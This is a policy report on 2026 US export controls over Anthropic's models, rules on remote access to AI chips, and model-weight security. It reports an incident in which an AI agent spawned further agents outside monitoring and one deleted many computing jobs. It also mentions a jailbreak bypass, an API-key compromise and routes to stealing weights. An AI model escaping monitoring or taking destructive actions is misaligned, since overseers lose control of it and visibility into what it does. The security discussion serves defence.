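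But section 744.22(b) covers specific exports that carry a risk of diversion, whereas Lutnick required a licence for every foreign person in the world, which would include a British intelligence agency and a Canadian lawyer. He did not explain which military uses the models made possible or how a typical customer might pass the models on. If any possibility of diversion were enough, BIS could use the section to control almost any product worldwide, and its list of countries would have little purpose.

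The licensing policy is another sign of a poor fit. BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial. That is sensible for a sale that might supply Chinese military intelligence, but the same presumption would apply to a French hospital's request to use Fable.

Commerce had often sent "is informed" letters before, particularly about semiconductor exports to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), those letters typically concerned specific counterparties, and the breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented.

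Rozenshtein is the more favourable of the scholars. Writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, he found the legal framework at least "facially plausible". Harvard Law Review, which had the text, called the letter's legal backing novel and uncertain. Their views overlap, though, because Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use of a model is an export. He thought a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

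Treasury sanctions might have avoided the argument about releases, since the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But sanctions are subject to the exception for informational materials, and Harvard Law Review finds no close equivalent to an is-informed letter in sanctions law. Commerce's case for requiring a licence seems strongest for the weights and for customers with a plausible link to military intelligence, but it was weak for every foreign user to need one.

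### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. They wanted to know whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public comment process, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether it had tested other developers' models against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted, and who would decide.

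Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The San Jose company, which employs Canadians who work from Canada, builds software that drafts court documents. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, and it planned to seek an injunction. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order went beyond what ECRA and emergency sanctions law allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the models were informational materials.

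Legion dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July. The case therefore left these questions undecided:

- whether a hosted model is technology under ECRA
- whether letting someone query it is an export or a release
- whether Commerce can use section 4817 before the identification process has covered a technology
- whether section 744.22(b) can support a requirement that covers every country
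- whether a model or its answers are informational materials
- whether a customer, as opposed to the company that received the letter, can challenge it.

### The terms of restoration

The letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. The letter did not mention Fable. Commerce therefore released the version with fewer safeguards first, but the government could vet 100 organisations, which it could not do for the public.

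When Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, he set out Anthropic's commitments. According to Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, the company agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or circumstances changed.

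Anthropic also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It offered staff and computing power for this work.

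Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. The proposal has four criteria: how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would need, and how easily others could find the technique. The bypass that led to the order would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's account is right, because other models could do the same things.

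The reported terms did not require Anthropic to check its users' nationality, and Fable returned to users around the world. Commerce had imposed a rule about foreign access and lifted it in exchange for better safeguards and closer cooperation, which have little to do with borders. This suggests that Commerce used export law mainly as leverage. Anthropic kept consulting the government even where it no longer needed a licence, and on 30 June it was still coordinating with officials over giving Mythos to more partners, including foreign ones.

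### How allies reacted

Unlike the January 2025 rule on weights, the June letter made no exceptions for companies from partner countries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the order made no allowance for Britain. The exemption of 26 June let a Dutch employee of a listed American company use Mythos again, but it did not help allied governments.

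Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on Washington's decisions. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the sudden loss of the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British think tank RUSI, described the order as part of a shift in which governments decide who may use advanced models as a matter of national security rather than open politics.

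A company like the Dutch insurer can lose access to a hosted model within hours, even if it has done nothing wrong and its data never leaves Europe. If the insurer had been using Fable, a contract with an Irish subsidiary would not have preserved its access.

### What followed

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had shared the partners' names with the government, and it called the restriction a short-term step. Accounts of the release mention no licence requirement, and the government may not have needed one after imposing one on Anthropic.

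The administration was also setting up a standing process. An executive order of 2 June, issued before the letter, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, but an administration official told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime".

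The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was unclear whether foreign governments could be among the "trusted partners" with early access. The EU declined Axios' request for comment and the UK did not respond, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

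On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, its main commitments are internal controls on advanced models, a team that checks them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* objects that companies still don't know when the government may intervene, on what grounds, or with which tools.

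BIS could answer some of this by publishing a control with technical thresholds. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary category on the control list, which would show every developer what level of ability concerns the government. BIS sends is-informed letters privately, so they give other developers no such guidance. Anthropic's letter became public because the company had to explain why its models had disappeared, but a developer that received one before launching a model might have no reason to disclose it.

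## How do US rules treat computing power rented from abroad?

In November 2026 BIS published an export control rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on 19 November. It sets a technical threshold based on rented computing power rather than a model's abilities. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

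### Renting as a substitute for buying

Customers who rent chips choose what program to run, unlike those who query a hosted model. They can upload their own data and code, train a model for several weeks, download the finished weights and cancel the contract. They can also take a model whose weights someone else has published, train it to remove its safeguards and run the result. The owner of the chips can see how many a customer is using, but often can't see what the customer is using them for.

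For a company that can't lawfully buy advanced chips, renting them is nearly as good as owning them, except that the chips' owner can cut off access. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that since 2022 BIS has restricted sales of these chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices are. These companies could still rent the chips in countries such as Malaysia, because no chip entered China and BIS's 2009 letter had left rented computing power outside the EAR.

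Chinese companies have used this route. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* gives the example of iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company that rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a path of least resistance for companies that cannot import the hardware.

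The rule's stated purpose is to treat remote access more like physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Unusually, the announcement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was split on whether to issue it.

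### What the new control covers

The main control, section 744.24 of the EAR, applies to the most advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

The restricted customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 countries in Country Group D:5. They include a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore but, as the section is worded, not a Dutch company's office in Shanghai, regardless of who works there. The June letter to Anthropic instead based its restrictions on each user's location and nationality.

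The control can also apply long after the chips have arrived. Suppose a Norwegian company buys 5,000 chips to serve local banks, and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The chips stay in the same racks, but BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, so the Norwegian company needs a licence. According to WilmerHale, this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must notify the buyer of these restrictions and keep a record of the notice.

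The EAR's usual licence exceptions don't apply unless BIS says they do, and BIS decides licence applications case by case. It can also impose the licence requirement by notifying a party directly in an "is-informed" letter.

A separate part of the rule covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. These shipments need a licence regardless of who will use the chips, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips in Malaysia without a licence under this part, but it still needs one under section 744.24 if it will rent more than the threshold to Chinese companies.

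### How much is 12 million TPP?

The threshold in section 744.24 is 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can multiply numbers and add up the results, which is most of the computation in training or running a model. It is twice the chip's peak rate of these multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989.5 trillion such steps per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

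Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them are just below the 12 million threshold and 758 are just above it. National Law Review (2026) makes the same calculation for other hardware. A rack here is a cabinet of 72 chips that work together.

| Hardware | TPP of each | Number that exceeds the threshold | Their aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
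| Nvidia H100 chip | 15,832 | 758 | 12,000,656 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 | 12,007,506 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 | 12,024,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 2,592,000 | 5 | 12,960,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 3,888,000 | 4 | 15,552,000 |

This threshold is low. The Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Even at its theoretical peak for 16-bit numbers, hardware totalling 12 million TPP would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, that rule's threshold for model weights. But much less computing is enough to adapt an existing model or run one for many users.

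Whether an operator needs a licence depends on how much computing power restricted companies can use, not on the size of its data centre. An operator with 20,000 H100s can rent 700 of them (about 11.1 million TPP) to one Chinese developer without a licence. If it rents another 100 to a second Chinese company, the total rises to about 12.7 million TPP and it needs a licence, because BIS appears to add together the computing power available to all restricted customers.

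BIS also counts "linked data centres" together. These are separate sites that share work and data as a single system, even if their only link is digital. An operator therefore can't avoid the control by splitting one service between two buildings. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers without any of them reaching the threshold. Training one large model across those sites would be difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results, and connecting the sites to do so might make them "linked". Running a finished model would be easier because each site can answer different users' queries, so the threshold is probably a better obstacle to training than to everyday use.

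### Checks on the customer's customers

A supplier needs a licence only if it knows of the restricted use or is aware that it is highly probable. The rule still discourages suppliers from avoiding questions. BIS expects a supplier to find out how the data centre checks its own customers, and to be able to hand that information over. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

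A company selling servers to the Norwegian data centre would therefore have to find out who rents computing power there and who owns those customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already taken a similar approach in January 2026, making checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of selling H200-class chips to China.

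Section 744.24 restricts companies according to where they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters, but the required checks must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries. National Law Review reports that the aim is to stop companies from escaping the rule by restructuring or spinning off a business. Holland & Knight reads the note on checks as extending the term "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. Suppose a Chinese fund owns 30% of a cloud customer headquartered in Singapore and can appoint most of its directors. The customer may have no parent company, but a cautious supplier would treat it as restricted.

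### Services that were already running

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, not just apply for one, if they want to continue. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Only these existing services get the 90 days; the rest of the rule took effect on publication.

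It is unclear what law a data centre would break by missing the deadline. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift, and does not specifically define "significant", although BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind. Continuing an existing service involves no new shipment or change of use, so it is hard to call it an export or a transfer. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres without a licence will instead "face future export restrictions" under the rule. That threat may be enough to make them comply, because a data centre that can't buy the next generation of American chips will soon lose customers.

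### The exception for recommender systems

The control does not apply to computing power that a data centre provides only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content based on things like a user's past behaviour. For example, a Chinese online shop could rent thousands of chips abroad to decide which shoes to show each visitor. Anyone relying on the exception must report to BIS the customer's name, the amount of computing power and the checks they made.

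The exception is narrow because the system must do nothing else. It can't generate text, images, software or other new content, or include a model designed to do so, which rules out general-purpose language models. The shop would lose the exception if it also used the system to write product descriptions.

### Does selling answers count as renting out chips?

An American developer might rent 20,000 H100s at a data centre in Frankfurt to run its model, and a Chinese company might then open an account and send prompts. The rule does not directly specify whether the Chinese company would have received access to computing power.

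There is a good argument that a company using a hosted model does not have remote access to the chips that run it. The company can't choose what the chips run, and it shares them with thousands of other customers. WilmerHale points out that the rule leaves "remote access" undefined, and says that it typically involves renting capacity. On this argument, the company is buying a service that runs on the chips rather than renting the chips.

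But BIS's explanation of the rule suggests the opposite. The restriction covers computing power provided "to or for" restricted companies. As Holland & Knight quotes it, BIS reads "for" to include remote access for a permitted customer that is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI stands for "super intelligence", but the rule seems to use the term for AI in general, since it applies it even to shopping recommendations. In the Frankfurt example, the developer is the data centre's permitted customer, and it provides a model to a Chinese company.

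The scope of the rules depends heavily on what "providing" a model means. It certainly covers handing over the weights. It could also cover selling access, which is how most companies obtain a commercial model. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the gap that BIS wanted to close as access to "the computing output" of advanced hardware. Until BIS clarifies the term, a developer would be wise to assume that running inference for Chinese companies counts as providing a model.

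If it does count, the sensible way to measure it is to include only the share of the chips that serves restricted companies. If those companies account for 3% of the use of the 20,000 chips in Frankfurt, their share is 600 chips, or about 9.5 million TPP, and the developer needs no licence. At 4%, their share is 800 chips, and the developer needs one. If the whole cluster counted, a single Chinese subscriber could push a large service over the threshold, which would then have little purpose. But measuring the share is awkward in practice, because demand varies from hour to hour and the rule is based on chips rather than prompts.

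A developer that owns its machines in Frankfurt does not fit BIS's example, because no separate data centre rents chips to it. It would be odd if ownership made a difference, since the Chinese company receives the same service either way.

The rule is clearer for training. BIS says the control covers a permitted customer that trains a model for a restricted company or takes part in training one. A Chinese developer therefore can't avoid the rule by paying a firm in Singapore to rent the chips and do the training. But if the firm trains a model for the general market and later sells a few subscriptions in China, it is much harder to say that it did the training "for" its Chinese subscribers.

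These readings come from BIS's explanatory preamble, and a court could read the text of section 744.24 more narrowly. The rule is also interim, with comments open until mid-January 2027, so BIS could still settle the question of inference in the rule's text.

### Data centres inside the US

The control applies to "any destination worldwide", but this does not include the US, because exports, reexports and in-country transfers all involve a foreign country. National Law Review therefore concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from a data centre in the US. This rule would not stop a Chinese developer from renting 800 H100s in Virginia, though someone would need to obtain a licence before the developer could rent them in Norway. Sanctions and the controls on helping with certain weapons would still apply.

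The table applies section 744.24 to several arrangements, assuming that the supplier or operator knows the facts and that all the chips are H100s.

| Arrangement | Does section 744.24 require a licence? |
|---|---|
| A Norwegian data centre rents 700 chips to a Chinese developer | No, if it serves no other restricted company |
| It rents 800 chips to the developer's subsidiary in Singapore | Yes |
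| It rents 800 chips to a Norwegian firm that trains a model for a Chinese company | Yes, on BIS's reading |
| It rents 20,000 chips to an American developer that sells Chinese companies access to its model | Probably, if their share exceeds the threshold |
| It rents 5,000 chips to a Chinese shop only for recommending products | No, if someone files the report |
| A data centre in Virginia rents 800 chips to a Chinese developer | No |

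There is less reason to worry about a data centre in Virginia, because American authorities can inspect it or order it to stop serving a customer, though these powers help only if someone knows who the customer is.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks. Customers who passed the identity check could still have rented computing power, so the rule would mainly have helped the government learn who was using it.

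The identity checks were based on an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The requirement to report AI training was based on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement but not for the identity checks. Commerce does not appear to have finalised either requirement. The November 2026 rule does not replace them, because its customer checks concern foreign data centres.

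### Were some rentals already illegal?

BIS also says that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. A rule from October of that year, now in section 744.23, requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now says that this phrase also covers chips exported on behalf of such an entity, including when the entity is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. Many companies took the phrase to mean only an entity that would receive the chips, but BIS says the control "is not, and has never been" limited in that way.

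The word "for" can have this meaning. If a Chinese company arranges for a data centre in Malaysia to buy 10,000 chips and then uses all of them, it is natural to say that the supplier exported the chips for that company. The 50% test is much harder to find in the phrase. National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention delivering computing power as a service, and treats BIS's position as a retroactive ban. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable.

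BIS is urging companies that broke the 2023 rule, under its current and disputed reading, to disclose this voluntarily. A company that does so may be admitting to a violation that a court would not recognise, but staying silent is risky because BIS may be right.

Nvidia seems to have used a similar test shortly before the rule came out. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia told data centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. That would satisfy the 50% test but not the new control. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's limit would let Chinese companies use 4,900, more than six times the new threshold.

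### Has Congress given BIS this power?

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. WilmerHale says the new rule seems to go beyond this, and to depart from the 2009 letter, by regulating the service that foreign companies provide with chips they already have. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate such access.

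BIS's legal position is strongest when a supplier ships new chips, because export controls have long depended on what the recipient will do with an item, and that can include renting it to a Chinese company. The position is weaker when a data centre changes its customers, because BIS then has to treat a rental contract as a transfer of the hardware. It is weakest for services that were running before the rule and have not changed. A court could therefore uphold the licence requirement for new shipments but reject the 90-day deadline.

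The bill that BIS supported, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. According to Latham & Watkins, it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or cloud services, to items subject to the EAR. The bill would let BIS make rules but would not itself require anyone to get a licence.

That definition is broader than the November rule. It has no exception for items in the US, and the Institute for Security and Technology says the bill is meant to clarify that US law can control some foreign access to computing power hosted in the US. It also covers any item subject to the EAR, not only chips. A model's software and unpublished weights appear to be subject to the EAR, so the bill could give Commerce a much stronger legal basis for a requirement like the one it imposed on Anthropic in June. BIS could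 then regulate a foreign customer's access without having to show that the customer had received the model.

Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, as sponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, and supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

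Part of the idea may become law sooner, through the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how pressure for tighter chip controls grew in November, partly because of allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, had helped supply restricted chips to China. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions backed by McCormick to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

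These provisions seem narrower than the Remote Access Security Act, which is not one of the three bills. They could still settle much of the argument over section 744.24 if they authorise controls on overseas rentals, but would do less to settle whether Commerce can restrict foreign access to a model hosted in the US. Another of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring inventory. Location tracking can expose smuggling, but it can't identify a remote customer, because a rented chip stays at its declared location.

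## Can access rules keep model weights from being stolen?

A licence requirement works on companies that obey the law. It won't stop someone who is willing to steal a model's weights, and the threat of a fine from BIS won't deter a foreign intelligence service. Access rules can therefore protect weights only by making the lawful holder take precautions before anyone tries to steal them.

### Who is in a position to copy the weights

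A claims handler at a Dutch insurer who uses a hosted model to summarize accidents does not receive the model's weights, however many summaries she requests, because the endpoint returns only the model's answers. Even a company that used a very large number of those answers to train an imitation of the model, a process called distillation, would not have the original weights.

An engineer who installs or repairs the model in Frankfurt may need permission to handle the weight files, and anyone who takes over that engineer's account gets the same permission. The company that owns the data centre controls the building and the machines. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Suppliers of chips and software could also introduce a weakness long before the weights arrive.

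The American research organisation RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to reach a model's weights, including exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribery and break-ins. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. If a developer guards one copy of the weights closely but forgets another, a thief can steal the forgotten copy.

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an API key, the credential that software uses to reach a model. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. They did not get any weights, and Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

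Anthropic's previous risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems, again without reaching weights. This suggests that Anthropic keeps its weights apart from its office systems, but it is weak evidence of how well they are protected against a thief looking for them.

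### What a rule can make the holder do

The simplest requirement is to limit how many people can read the weight files, because a thief can bribe, threaten or trick any of them. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Developers can limit access with less disruption to research by having researchers use software that runs their experiments on the weights without letting them copy the files.

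A rule can also require two people to approve any sensitive operation, so that one dishonest employee or one stolen account is not enough to carry it out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable states, requires at least one of the two to have passed the strictest level of vetting. It suggests splitting a cryptographic secret between them so that neither can act alone. Two-person approval helps little if the second person approves whatever the first one sends, so a good rule would also specify what the second person has to check.

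Encrypting stored weights protects them only if the thief can't also get the key. The usual solution is to keep the key in dedicated hardware that releases it only under set conditions. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a version from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, for weights that leave the developer's servers. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves that it meets conditions the developer has signed, and the developer can withdraw access if those conditions change.

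A contract can contain the same conditions, but once the weights are in someone else's data centre, the developer has no technical means of enforcing it. The standard provides that means. Its one acknowledged limit is that it can't distinguish an authorised key from one that an attacker has already extracted from the hardware.

Weights are also exposed while the model is running, because the chips need them in readable form. Confidential computing can hide the weights from the machine's operator, just as it can hide the insurer's claims. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues found that gaps remained in 2026. Makers of commercial AI chips still do not design their protections to withstand physical attacks.

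Logging matters because stealing a file leaves the original in place, so nobody misses it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied something instead, there might have been no sign of it.

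An independent audit can show when a holder of model weights is wrong about its defences or exaggerates them. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Outsiders can't do this kind of testing from published documents. Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval, hardware security keys and limits on outbound data, but it has redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. The redactions are reasonable because the caveats could help an attacker. However, a rule that relies on publication will miss such details, which is an argument for giving an auditor confidential access.

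### How long a copy takes

The weights of a large model are unusually big files, so a host can protect them by limiting how fast data can leave. If a model has one trillion parameters and stores each in one byte, its weights take up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed in bits per second gives the time needed to copy them.

| Outbound speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
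|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days |

An attacker copying the weights at 10 gigabits per second might finish before anyone had responded to an alarm. At 1 megabit per second, the copy would take three months, giving the holder time to notice, and by then the developer may have replaced the model with a better one. Thiergart and colleagues want the limit on transfer speed built into hardware, so that it still holds if an attacker has got past every other defence undetected.

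How much a limit on outgoing data disrupts normal work depends on what else has to leave. A connection of 1 megabit per second carries about 125,000 characters of plain text, or roughly 20,000 English words, each second. If the model writes 40 words a second for each user, the connection can serve about 500 people at once. This might suit a research team, but a public service with millions of users needs far more. The draft standard assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, and calls for other controls where it isn't. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

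A tight limit would also affect how developers distribute their own models. The draft standard requires any transfer too large for the connection to travel on encrypted physical media. If the US parent in the insurer's example followed this rule, it would ship drives to Frankfurt to install each new model.

The calculated times double if the model uses two bytes per parameter and halve if it uses half a byte. The calculation assumes a single connection carrying no legitimate traffic and a limit that works as designed. It doesn't apply to someone who carries a drive out of the building. A 93-day delay helps only if somebody is checking the traffic during that time.

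The limit also doesn't protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of a developer's know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

### RAND's security levels and what developers meet

In 2024 RAND proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers a system should be able to resist. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Many later standards and company policies refer to these levels.

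| Level | Attackers it should resist | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on outbound data |
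| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND intended the levels as benchmarks, not as a certification standard for companies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some believed SL3's measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a leading state's highest-priority operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

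Estimates of where developers stand are mostly informal. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart put most leading laboratories between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 commentary, put them broadly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with progress towards another, hardware limits on outbound data, which the company currently limits through its network.

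Together, these suggest some improvement over the year, but they are two people's judgements, not audit findings. A more exact test has existed only since August 2026, when RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) set out 262 specific controls for SL3. RAND designed them so that a company could put them in place within six to twelve months.

Anthropic's own account is stronger evidence of how much current security can do. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company aims its current protections at criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use new methods of attack, which it says no frontier developer can currently stop. A company has little reason to understate its security in public, so this is probably right. Today's measures should stop many thieves, but they may not stop the ones that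 export controls are mainly about.

### Binding and voluntary rules

Governments have mostly left it to developers to decide how well to protect their weights. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of the holder |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded; never enforced | Meet security conditions to hold the most advanced closed weights abroad |
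| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act is binding; signing the Code is voluntary | Protect the most capable general-purpose models adequately; the Code gives specific measures |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to apply from January 2027 | Duties that largely follow California's |
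| Developers' own policies | Voluntary | Whatever the developer has promised |

The Diffusion Rule made security a condition of moving weights abroad. BIS wanted developers to store the most advanced models outside the US only under "stringent security conditions", and planned to consider the security measures a recipient had agreed to when deciding on a licence. Because it expected some of this to take time, it gave companies until January 2026 to meet three of the conditions for data centres, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. Requiring security was the most direct way to make export law protect weights, because a company that didn't secure them couldn't lawfully receive them. The rule never took practical effect, so nobody knows how well BIS would have checked compliance.

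With the rule gone, export law doesn't specify how the Irish subsidiary must guard the weights it receives. But if the model is among the most capable, the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives some detail on what "adequate" means. A developer that signs the Code has to state which attackers it intends to resist, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. The Code's measures include encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every place that holds a copy, restricting access, and having outsiders test the defences. The Code also requires a "state-of-the-art" framework (quoted in METR, 2025), which it defines as going beyond best practice. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it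 complies with the Act.

SB 53 works mainly through disclosure. A large developer must describe how it protects its weights, and it breaks the law if it does not do what it has described. The law does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer can comply with weak protections as long as it describes them accurately. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Still, the law lets California's attorney general enforce promises that were once voluntary, which makes it harder for a company to abandon a safeguard quietly.

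Voluntary commitments to secure model weights are common but differ in ambition. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists weight security among their shared components. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy anticipated a future standard that would resist theft by states, whereas Google DeepMind planned only as far as SL4. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 policy mentions SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, which it separates from what the company will do on its own.

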